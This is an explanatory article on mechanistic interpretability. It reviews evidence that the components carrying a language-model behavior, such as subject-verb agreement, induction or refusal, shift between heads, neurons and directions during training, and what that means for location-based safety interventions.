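# Do learned behaviors move inside neural networks during training, and do safety methods aimed at one location keep working?

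## What does it mean for a behavior to have a location in a network, and to move?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output, and how they do it. Researchers have traced a range of language-model behaviors, from completing a fact to refusing a dangerous request, to fairly small sets of parts. Some safety methods act on exactly those parts. But developers often keep training a model after researchers have studied it, and the findings may not hold for the next version. To tell whether behaviors move during training, we first need to define what a behavior's location in a network is and what evidence would show that it had changed.

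### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so contributions pile up on the way through the stack. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after $L$ layers as

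$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector for the token and the other two terms are what the two kinds of machinery in layer $\ell$ add to it.

Attn stands for the attention heads. Each head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model needs some head to carry the information that "keys" is plural forward to where it predicts the verb. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result again. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Pythia-1B, a small open model often used in this literature, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components (Ji, Wang and Sun,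 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*). Each MLP contains 8,192 neurons, so a search at the level of individual neurons has about 131,000 candidates.

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular input. In Pythia-1B, a residual-stream activation has 2,048 entries, so it is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Concepts often correspond to directions in such a space and not to single neurons. The further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and adding more of that direction pushes the output toward the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, with known exceptions. The most important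 example for safety is refusal. A refusal direction is the average activation on requests a model refuses minus the average on requests it answers. A behavior's location can therefore mean the components that produce it or its direction in activation space, and either can change without the other.

Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights slightly after each batch. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or decline harmful requests. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints for each model, which is why so much of the research on how mechanisms move uses Pythia.

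### How researchers find a location

The bluntest method is ablation, which means removing one component's output and measuring how much the behavior degrades. Replacing the output with zero can mislead, because zero has no special meaning inside a network and later layers may never receive it in normal operation. The behavior may then degrade more because the input is unusual than because the component's contribution is missing. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average output over a set of inputs.

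Even replacing a component's activation with its average removes everything the component contributes, relevant or not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difficulty with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A component might matter there because it encodes that the text is English, that the sentence states a fact, or which landmark is under discussion. Activation patching isolates the landmark information by changing only what differs between two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting a single component's activation with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information about the landmark.

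Copying activations from a run on the altered prompt into a run on the intact one tests whether a component is necessary for the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can disagree, so a researcher who runs only one of them can miss part of a circuit. If either of two heads can produce the behavior alone, breaking one has no effect, but restoring one brings the behavior back. If the behavior needs both heads, breaking either one removes it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

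Patching each component separately requires one run per component, which takes a lot of compute with 131,000 neurons. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies each activation (or the difference between its values on two prompts) by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Scoring every connection in the network takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Because the estimate treats a curved function as a straight line, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use it only to generate candidates in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, then check them by intervention.

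A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits to predict some property from a layer's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is there. Ji and colleagues distinguish this from whether the network uses the information, which only an intervention can settle, and they point to earlier work on networks with decodable variables that go unused. If a probe for some property works best at layer 10 early in training and at layer 14 later, the layer where the property is easiest to decode has changed, but this is not yet evidence that any function has moved.

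### Measuring how much a component matters

Yao and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency clearly and report numbers that help illustrate the definitions. They study subject-verb agreement and measure the agreement gap, $G$, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probabilities for "is" and "are", averaged over many sentences. On prompts like "The key to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at the end of training has a gap of +3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 in favor of the correct verb. On the plural versions, the gap is −3.48.

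Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the component's activation gives way to its average:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{normal}} - G_{\text{averaged}}}{G_{\text{normal}}}$$

Averaging out attention head 7 in layer 13 lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so the head's necessity is (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, or 67%.

Sufficiency is the share of a full switch from singular to plural that results from swapping only this component's activation for its value on the other sentence:

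$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{normal}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{normal}} - G_{\text{other}}}$$

Replacing that one head's activation with its activation from the plural sentence lowers the gap on the singular sentence from 3.48 to −1.25. Changing the whole sentence to the plural one would lower it to −3.48. The head's sufficiency is therefore (3.48 + 1.25) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 68%.

A head can be "sufficient" in the swap test without necessarily being able to produce agreement by itself. A head in layer 13 of 16 receives the output of earlier layers, so its activation on the plural sentence already reflects their work in identifying the subject and its number. Swapping the head transfers that result. Barez and colleagues use a stricter convention, knocking out everything outside the chosen set and measuring how much of the performance survives. A single late head could score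 well on the swap and close to zero on the knockout. Sufficiency at two checkpoints is therefore comparable only if both figures come from the same convention and the same prompts, since patching results hold only for the kind of input that produced them.

### What counts as movement

A behavior relocates when it persists through training but the components or directions that cause it change. A behavior that fades has not relocated. Evidence of relocation would be stable performance at two checkpoints, while one set of components or directions becomes less necessary and sufficient for the behavior and another becomes more so. Several quite different changes fit this description.

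The simplest kind of movement is a change in which heads or neurons produce the behavior. Researchers usually measure it with Jaccard overlap, the number of components on both checkpoints' lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-ten lists that share eight heads have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) set cut-offs before running their experiments. They would conclude that fine-tuning had kept the same heads and changed their influence if the overlap was above 0.6, and that a new set had taken over if it was below 0.3. The cut-offs are conventions, but setting them in advance makes it much harder to read a hoped-for result into the data.

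A behavior can move to new heads in the same layer without changing depth, or it can move to earlier or later layers. Pandere and colleagues check for a change in depth by comparing the median layer of the important heads before and after tuning.

A circuit can also shrink or grow. Yao and colleagues measure its size as the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that together reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. A change in size can lower the overlap even when no neuron has taken on a new role. For example, if a circuit shrinks from 42 neurons to 21 of the same neurons, the overlap is only 0.5. When the overlap is low, it therefore helps to check first whether one circuit contains the other.

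Sometimes the components stay the same but the connections between them change, as when neurons that fed one head come to feed another. Patching one component at a time can miss this change. Path patching can detect it, because it replaces the signal along a single connection and leaves the component's other outputs alone. Pandere and colleagues therefore score connections separately from heads, and would label a case with stable heads and altered connections as "rewired edges". *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also scores connections, keeps only those above the 95th percentile, and counts which ones appear and disappear during fine-tuning. With any such threshold, a connection whose score falls from just above it to just below it counts as deleted, even if its effect has barely changed.

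Finally, the direction that represents a concept can rotate. The same layer still represents the concept, with the same effect, but along a different line in activation space. A list of the heads involved would not reveal this change, but a method that relies on the old direction could still fail.

### Override

Fine-tuning often changes a model's behavior while leaving the earlier mechanism intact but outweighed by something new. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that in small synthetic settings, fine-tuning typically added a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that were still there. The model could use them again after only a few steps of further training on a task that relied on them.

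Researchers can distinguish override from relocation by removing whatever they suspect is overriding the old behavior and checking whether that behavior returns without retraining. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, using two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family that gave harmful answers to 29% to 45% of requests on two standard test sets. They scored neurons by the size of their weights times the strength of their inputs, then deleted those that ranked high on reasoning problems but not on safety data. Harmful answers became clearly less common. Deleting a random 20% of neurons made no difference, so general damage does not explain the recovery.

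That is good evidence that a refusal mechanism survived the reasoning training, but it doesn't show where the mechanism is now. The same training run could have both moved and masked it. Showing that it stayed in place would also require ablating, in the pruned model, the components that carried refusal before the reasoning training, and checking that refusal disappears again.

### A spare copy

Networks often have more than one part that can do the same job. In one well-studied circuit, certain heads copy a name into the answer. When researchers ablated those heads, others that had contributed little began copying it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups replace about 70% of what the ablated part contributed. Ablating a head that contributed 3 units would then lower the total by only about 0.9 units.

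This kind of backup can be mistaken for relocation when someone deletes a component, trains the model further, and finds the behavior elsewhere. The backup takes over within a single forward pass, without any weight changes, so repeating the deletion and measuring before any training can detect it. If the second place already produces the behavior, later training did not put it there. Ablating the suspected pair together, or searching again after each removal, reveals backups that a dominant component hides. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) used repeated searches of this kind in models that handle both images and text. In Qwen2.5-VL, the first round confirmed 76 safety neurons, the second 22 more, and the third another 7.

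In a mixed case, a spare component may do almost nothing at one checkpoint, then become the main carrier of the behavior over thousands of further steps as the original fades. This counts as relocation because the causal roles have changed, even though the spare existed all along. Patching the untouched model at both checkpoints would show the change.

### An unreliable measurement

The third possibility is that the location was never well determined. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the circuit an algorithm returns can change with a new batch of similar prompts, and also when the prompts are reworded. They attribute the effect of rewording to the model itself, which tends to use different circuits for different phrasings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also found that circuits were unstable when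 the data were resampled. If two searches of the same checkpoint return different circuits, searches of different checkpoints will too, and the difference will look like movement.

The remedy is to run the whole search several times on one checkpoint and record how well the results agree. Overlap between checkpoints is informative only where it falls below this repeat baseline. Comparing the overlap with chance is not enough, because two random top-ten lists from Pythia-1B's 128 heads would share fewer than one head on average, and nearly any method, even a bad one, would beat that.

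*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama-3-8B for sparse sets of neurons that can produce refusal on their own, and followed them through the early stages of safety training. The overlap between successive checkpoints ran from 0.98 down to 0.78, which Yu and colleagues interpret as gradual structural drift. Independent searches of one checkpoint overlapped by only 0.26. The two figures are not comparable, because each search in the series started from the previous checkpoint's result, which favors finding a similar set, while the independent searches had no such starting point. A fair baseline would repeat the search at a single checkpoint, starting each time from the previous checkpoint's result. Yu and colleagues take the 0.26 as a sign that the model has many valid, redundant refusal circuits. If they are right, the location found for refusal depends partly on which circuit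 the search happens to reach.

Researchers can also check for movement without comparing lists, by ablating the components found at the earlier checkpoint in the later one. If the behavior collapses as badly as it did when they were ablated at the earlier checkpoint, it still depends on them, regardless of the overlap score.

### Matching features across checkpoints

Researchers can repeat an ablation of a head or neuron at later checkpoints because these components have fixed addresses. Head 7 of layer 13, for example, is the same block of weights at every checkpoint of a run. Directions in the residual stream lack such an address because the architecture has no preferred axes there. Training can therefore rotate a representation, and the parts that use it, with little or no effect on the output.

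Suppose refusal lies along (1, 0) in a two-dimensional space at one checkpoint and along (0.6, 0.8) at a later one, and the later layers have adjusted to match. The model refuses just as before. Someone still measuring along (1, 0) picks up 60% of the signal and might conclude that refusal has weakened. Someone who extracts features from each checkpoint separately and compares them might report that one feature vanished and another appeared. Barez and colleagues warn of this second error in dictionary learning, a family of methods that break activations down into many candidate directions. These methods currently cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one it only rotated.

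Researchers therefore have to match features across checkpoints before comparing them. One method pairs directions that respond to the same inputs at both checkpoints. Another uses a crosscoder, which fits a single shared dictionary to both. A third initializes each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one, which keeps the labels aligned but, like the chained searches in *SafeEvo*, biases the results toward continuity. All three methods establish only a correlation between features. To show that two directions have the same effect, a researcher has to add or remove each one at its own checkpoint and compare the results.

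### Methods that depend on a location

Five kinds of safety intervention rest on a location found at one moment in training:

- Pruning deletes the neurons, heads or weights that an unwanted behavior depends on.
- Fact editing rewrites the MLP weights that seem to store a particular association, usually after a form of patching called causal tracing, whose value as a guide to where to edit is in dispute.
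- Localized unlearning trains a model to lose specified knowledge while confining the changes to the components that appear to hold it.
- Safety-neuron protection freezes the neurons that refusal relies on while someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose, or repairs them afterwards.
- Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations each time the model runs, or removes a direction from them, and so depends on that direction keeping its meaning as the weights around it change.

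## Do the components that carry a behavior change during pretraining?

All five methods rely on a location found at one checkpoint still being correct later in training. Pretraining is a good place to test this because a few developers have released checkpoints from the whole run, and simple behaviors often stop improving early. If the components that carry a behavior keep changing after it stops improving, better performance can't explain the change.

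### The same steps, carried out by different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied four simple tasks throughout the pretraining of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" and should continue with "Ann". In trained models, some attention heads first detect that "Tom" has appeared twice. A second group then uses this information to keep later heads from attending to "Tom". Finally, name-mover heads copy "Ann" to the output, while other late heads lower the probability of "Tom".

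The heads that fill these roles change during training. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost that role at about 30 billion. The model also has successor heads, which continue sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday". The main successor head, in layer 5, lost this behavior toward the end of training, as a head in layer 11 became better at it. The model still performed its tasks about as well as before.

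To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended, at each checkpoint, on the kind of head that should feed it. They divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating everything that could feed the step. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, with no sharp shifts as individual heads gained or lost roles. But they identified the heads for each role again at every checkpoint, so the ratio could have stayed high even if every head had changed. The result is reassuring for someone who wants to know how a model solves a task, but much less so for someone who plans to delete or freeze particular heads.

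The scores for individual heads in Pythia-160M also describe how a head behaves on test inputs, not how much the model's answer depends on it. Yao and colleagues measured that dependence directly for subject-verb agreement. Through step 512, all of their models got less than 2% of sentence pairs right because they always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% of pairs, with an agreement gap of 3.21. At the end of training it was right on 94.8%, with a gap of 3.48. The model had therefore learned the behavior in the first 2% of training, but the heads responsible for it and the number of neurons needed at the subject kept changing for much longer.

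| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 | Neurons needed at the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | 3.5% or less | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

Each percentage is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency. Layers count from 0, so layer 15 is the last.

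This is a clear case of relocation. The behavior held steady while one head's share fell from about half to almost nothing and another's rose from almost nothing to two thirds. An unstable search is unlikely to explain the shift, because Yao and colleagues tested every head at every checkpoint. The shift also wasn't a backup taking over for a deleted component, because nobody had deleted one.

The two old heads, in layer 15, took the subject's number almost entirely from the subject itself. By the end of training, the new head, in layer 13, also took it from the preposition, such as "to" in "the key to the cabinet". Swapping only what the new head receives from the subject produced 38% of a full switch between singular and plural, and swapping only what it receives from the preposition produced 18%. The algorithm is otherwise the same in outline, as Tigges and colleagues would predict.

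Because Pythia-1B is a single training run, Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, each with a different random seed. The leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six runs and stayed the same in the other four. The set of top three heads changed in all ten.

### Neurons and features that persist

The circuit in the table mostly shrank rather than being rebuilt from scratch. Of the 83 neurons in it at step 5,000, 70 were already among the 555 at step 2,000. The Jaccard overlap between those two sets is only 0.12, mostly because they differ so much in size. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 20 of them were still in the set at step 50,000 and 18 at the end of training.

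Some of the small losses may be measurement error. When Yao and colleagues changed one detail of their scoring method, 8 of the top 50 neurons (16%) changed. The core of the circuit at the subject lost a similar share over 125,000 training steps, 3 of 21 neurons (14%), so it may hardly have changed.

The head through which these neurons acted did change. Yao and colleagues used a version of path patching to measure how much of each neuron's effect on the verb passed through each head. Early in training, the top-ranked neurons acted mainly through head 7 of layer 15. Later, many acted through both that head and head 7 of layer 13, and by the end most acted through the layer-13 head. Neurons after the heads likewise came to depend on the layer-13 head's output.

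Every later head can read a neuron's output from the residual stream, so changes in the heads' weights could change the route with little or no change in the neurons. A safety method that intervenes on the early neurons might therefore keep working after one that intervenes on the head has stopped.

Two of the ten Pythia-410M runs are exceptions. Both had loss spikes, sudden jumps in prediction error from which training then recovers. In one run, 12 neurons met the criterion at step 50,000 and 30 met it at the end, with no overlap. The model could do agreement throughout, so training appears to have replaced all the neurons behind a working behavior. The other run lost much of its ability to do agreement and then relearned it. Only 1 of its 35 earlier neurons was in the final set.

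In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of persistence in features instead of neurons. They fitted separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Sparse autoencoders are a form of dictionary learning in which only a few directions, here 32, are active at a time, and each direction counts as a feature. They then matched features across checkpoints if they were active on the same tokens. About 50 features in each model kept a match through at least four of the six checkpoints after the first. Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one already existed at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

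By then these features already responded to much the same tokens as they would at the end. But their directions were still close to random relative to the final ones, and turned toward them over the rest of training. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions back into the final Pythia-160M, the model's loss rose by 0.96 from its normal level of about 2.9. Deleting the features raised it by about as much (0.90). So a direction recorded early in training can be useless later, even if the model still represents the same thing.

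We can't learn much about behaviors from this. Nearly all of the increase in loss in Pythia-160M came from 19 features that respond to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese text. Deleting the 32 features with clearer meanings, such as those for discourse markers, had no measurable effect. Fitting each autoencoder separately could also make directions look more different than they are.

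Whether circuits generally shrink depends on what one counts. Ji and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's circuit for bracket matching (closing brackets in the right order) shrank. They added heads and MLPs one at a time until the circuit recovered 80% of the model's preference for the correct bracket. This took 24 components at step 1,000, 16 at step 16,000 and 13 at the end of training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for factual recall in OLMo-7B. The number of active heads, out of 1,024, rose from 113 at step 5,000 to 423 at the end of training.

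These results are compatible because a few heads can come to carry most of a behavior while many others start to contribute a little. Yao and colleagues and Ji and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that reproduces most of an effect, whereas Hakimi and colleagues counted every head whose contribution passed a fixed threshold often enough on 160 facts, many of which the model was still learning. Tigges and colleagues, who counted heads and MLPs in four tasks, saw circuit sizes go up and down with no clear pattern.

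### What happens to heads that drop out

A head that no longer performs its old role may have stopped contributing, or may now contribute in another way. The best evidence on this comes from induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Ada Quill" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed "Ada" the last time and raises the probability of "Quill". This works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test it on random pairs, where knowledge of the world doesn't help.

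Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, ran this test at up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its MLP weights. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended at least 50 times as strongly to the correct token as it did elsewhere. The overlap between the heads that qualified when the behavior first appeared and the final set was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. With cut-offs from 30 to 100, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

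These circuits have only three or four heads at the end of training, so one head more or less changes the overlap a lot. No head dropped out in OLMo, so its overlap of a third means that one of the three final heads was there from the start and two joined it. The other two models did lose heads. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

Xu then zeroed the heads that had faded and compared the damage with that from zeroing random heads in the same layers. In Pythia, zeroing the three faded heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did not lower it at the end of training. By then, all three had left the circuit and become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text.

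In OLMoE, removing the faded heads lowered performance by 10.3 points at the start and still lowered it by 4.0 points at the end. One of them had become an attention sink, and removing it alone lowered performance by only 0.3 points. Another had started to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, and removing it caused a 3.1-point drop. A model has to find that earlier occurrence to continue a repeated sequence, so this head now had a different role in the same circuit. Xu checked this with a head that had always detected duplicates and had never behaved like an induction head. Removing it caused a 3.2-point drop, while removing random heads from its layer caused a drop of about 0.5 points.

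A change in a head's attention pattern is therefore poor evidence that a behavior no longer depends on that head. Someone who searched OLMoE for induction heads at both checkpoints would have concluded that its strongest early heads no longer mattered, which was wrong for at least one of them.

But by the end of training, accuracy on this test was only 4% to 5%, so removing heads could not have lowered it by 10 points. The behavior had weakened, at least on random tokens, so some early heads may have stopped contributing without others taking over their share. In OLMoE, part of the function clearly did pass to new heads, since removing the ones that joined late lowered accuracy by 1.7 points at the start and 4.3 at the end. Xu also had only one training run per model. The ten agreement runs differ so much from one another that any particular induction head probably wouldn't change in the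 same way in a second run.

No head that became an attention sink ever stopped being one, and the number of sinks rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Some roles therefore seem much more stable than others.

Results on factual recall are similar. Hakimi and colleagues sorted the attention heads of OLMo-7B by whether they contribute throughout a sentence, on the names in it, on the answers to one type of question (such as capital cities), or on the answer for a single fact. The set of heads that contribute throughout a sentence stayed largely the same from early in training. For heads tied to single facts, the overlap between the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model was only 0.2.

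That figure is less striking than it seems, because the last intermediate checkpoint Hakimi and colleagues examined was step 200,000 and training ended after step 650,000. They also traced contributions without ablating anything, so a head whose contribution hovered around the threshold would seem to switch roles repeatedly. The MLPs looked far more stable than the heads, but the researchers treated each MLP as a single unit, so much could change among its thousands of neurons without affecting the result.

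Ji and colleagues did use ablation, and saw three heads in layer 7 of Pythia-1B exchange a role in bracket matching. At step 1,000, zeroing head 4 lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 0.28, while zeroing head 5 or head 2 had almost no effect. At step 3,000, heads 5 and 2 each contributed more than 0.2, and removing head 4 raised the preference. By the end, only head 2 still made a positive contribution, of 0.22. These effects are small compared with the model's whole preference, which is about 3.5 on a version of the task with more types of bracket. The effect of head 4 also changed sign three times across the five checkpoints they list, and the model was still learning the task, so I would not put much weight on the exact order in which the heads took over.

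Their results for layer 0 show how redundancy can look like movement. At step 32,000, zeroing all eight heads of that layer lowered the preference by 2.80, but the effects of zeroing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. At the end of training, zeroing them together lowered it by 1.56, and the separate effects added up to 1.33. The model had come to depend on the layer less, but the heads no longer compensated for one another, so ablating them one by one would make the function seem to have moved into layer 0 late in training. The size of the joint effect also depends on the ablation method. In a separate test at the end of training, zeroing the eight heads lowered the preference by 1.78, while replacing their outputs with averages lowered it by only 0.14.

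### How far functions move in depth

Agreement gives the best measure of distance, because Yao and colleagues identified the leading head at both ends of each run. These are the runs in which it changed:

| Run | Leading head at step 2,000 | Leading head at the end | Change in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B (16 layers) | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 13, head 7 | 2 earlier |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers), seed 2 | Layer 23, head 10 | Layer 21, head 9 | 2 earlier |
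| Seed 3 | Layer 23, head 11 | Layer 23, head 0 | None |
| Seed 4 | Layer 17, head 8 | Layer 22, head 6 | 5 later |
| Seed 6 | Layer 21, head 6 | Layer 22, head 4 | 1 later |
| Seed 8 | Layer 22, head 7 | Layer 16, head 13 | 6 earlier |
| Seed 9 | Layer 23, head 1 | Layer 16, head 14 | 7 earlier |

In all ten Pythia-410M runs, the leading head was in the last third of the network both early and late in training. This makes sense for a head that has to come after the layers that compute the subject's number. The moves had no common direction, and the longest covered 7 of the 24 layers. Seeds 3 and 4 are the runs with loss spikes, so the five-layer move in seed 4 followed a partial loss of the behavior. In seed 9, the final leading head had a score of only 32%, so much of the behavior there must depend on other heads.

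The results for induction are similarly mixed. In Pythia, the same layer 4 head was strongest at the start and at the end, while a head in layer 5 faded and one in layer 7 joined. OLMo kept its heads in layers 2 and 4 and gained one in layer 12, so the circuit spread rather than moved. The bracket-matching exchange took place entirely within layer 7.

The change of successor heads in Pythia-160M, from layer 5 to layer 11 of 12, would be the largest move of all, but the evidence is scores for how the heads behave, with no test of whether one head took over the other's effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits fluctuate most in their smallest models. For factual recall, Hakimi and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers (10 to 18 of 32) changed roles less often than heads near either end, but they did not track whether a given role moved to a later or earlier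 layer.

None of these studies found a steady migration of functions toward earlier or later layers. Most changes are between heads in the same layer or a few layers apart, with occasional longer jumps. The studies cover pretraining and fairly simple behaviors, mostly in models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and fine-tuning may act differently. The agreement runs give a rough idea of how precise a target can be. In Pythia-410M, the leading head at step 2,000 was still the leading head at the end of training in four of ten runs. The final leading head was in the same layer as the earlier one in five runs, and within two layers of it in seven.

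## Why would training move a function that already works?

In the Pythia models, the set of attention heads responsible for subject-verb agreement often changed after the models had learned it. This is possible because the loss depends only on a model's output, and many internal arrangements give the same output. Training can therefore move a function from one set of heads to another without raising the loss. Pruning, by contrast, raises the loss, so further training directly favors rebuilding the lost function.

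### Two heads that share a job

Suppose heads A and B contribute the numbers $a$ and $b$ to an output that should equal 1. The loss is

$$L = (a + b - 1)^2$$

This is zero at (0.9, 0.1), at (0.2, 0.8), and everywhere on the straight line between them. But the two ends of that line look quite different under ablation:

| $(a, b)$ | Loss | Loss without A | Loss without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
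| (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |

The function has moved from A to B, although the output never changed. A safety method that targeted A before the move would have little to act on afterward.

Ji and colleagues use almost the same example to introduce singular learning theory, which describes a trained network by how far its weights can move without changing its predictions. The loss is $(u+v)^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the changes in $a$ and $b$ from any perfect solution. The settings with a loss below a small $\epsilon$ form a strip whose area shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the data fixed $a$ and $b$ separately, those settings would form a small disc whose area would shrink much faster, like $\epsilon$. The exponent is called the local learning coefficient, and each direction that the data leave free lowers it.

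A flat loss allows the function to move, but the gradient is zero all along the line, so something else has to cause the movement.

### How weight decay chooses between equal solutions

One possible cause is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

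To see which split the penalty favors, write each contribution as the product of two weights, one that reads the input and one that writes the output. Attention heads have this structure too, since each multiplies a value matrix by an output matrix. Give A an input signal of 1 and B a signal of 2:

$$a = pq, \qquad b = 2rs$$

Because $p^2 + q^2 = (p-q)^2 + 2pq$, the cheapest way to produce $a$ is to set $p = q$, at a cost of $2pq = 2a$. For B, $rs$ only has to equal $b/2$, so the cheapest cost is $2rs = b$. The smallest sum of squared weights is therefore

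$$2a + b$$

This comes to 1.9 at (0.9, 0.1), 1.2 at (0.2, 0.8) and 1.0 at (0, 1). Weight decay favors B until A contributes nothing.

The function moves from A to B in small steps. Decay shrinks all four weights by the same proportion, so the output falls just short of 1. The gradient then raises both contributions, but B grows twice as fast relative to its size because its input is twice as strong. B ends up slightly larger than before and A slightly smaller, and the cycle repeats. At least one of B's weights must be nonzero at the start, because if both were zero, neither would receive a gradient.

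This result depends on each head using a product of weights. With a single weight per head, the penalty would be $a^2 + b^2/4$, which is smallest at (0.2, 0.8), so A would keep part of the function. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves more generally that penalizing the squared weights of two matrices that multiply each other has the same local minima as penalizing the nuclear norm of their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of the product's strengths along its separate directions. In a simplified two-layer linear network, this penalty removes every direction weaker than the penalty coefficient. Language models can also reach the same loss with different structures. In *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), LLaMA models with 124 to 500 million parameters were easier to compress when the penalty acted directly on the nuclear norm, and their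 validation loss was the same as with standard decay.

The toy model has only one input and one target number, and nothing downstream distinguishes A's contribution from B's. Real heads serve many functions at once, so a head that is inefficient for one may still be worth keeping for another. B's stronger signal is also an assumption, and a real network may have no underused head with that advantage.

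### From memorization to a cheaper general solution

The clearest evidence that weight decay can replace a working mechanism comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and learns to handle new ones only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network soon got the 30% of pairs in its training data right, but failed on most others until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

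The trained network represents each number as positions on circles and adds by rotating, using five frequencies. A memorized table of answers doesn't depend on those five in particular, so Nanda and colleagues could track the two solutions separately. They removed the five frequencies from the output to measure memorization, and removed everything else to measure the rotation method.

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
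|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, even without the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Training loss stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Memorized answers faded and test loss dropped suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network kept answering its training pairs correctly while the mechanism producing those answers changed. But the ablation acts on frequencies in the output, so it doesn't show whether the neurons involved also changed.

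The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup. Without weight decay or some other regularization, the network never grokked. Noise from random batches can't be the cause, because every update used the whole training set. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that networks learn the general solution slowly, but that pressures such as weight decay favor it once it exists.

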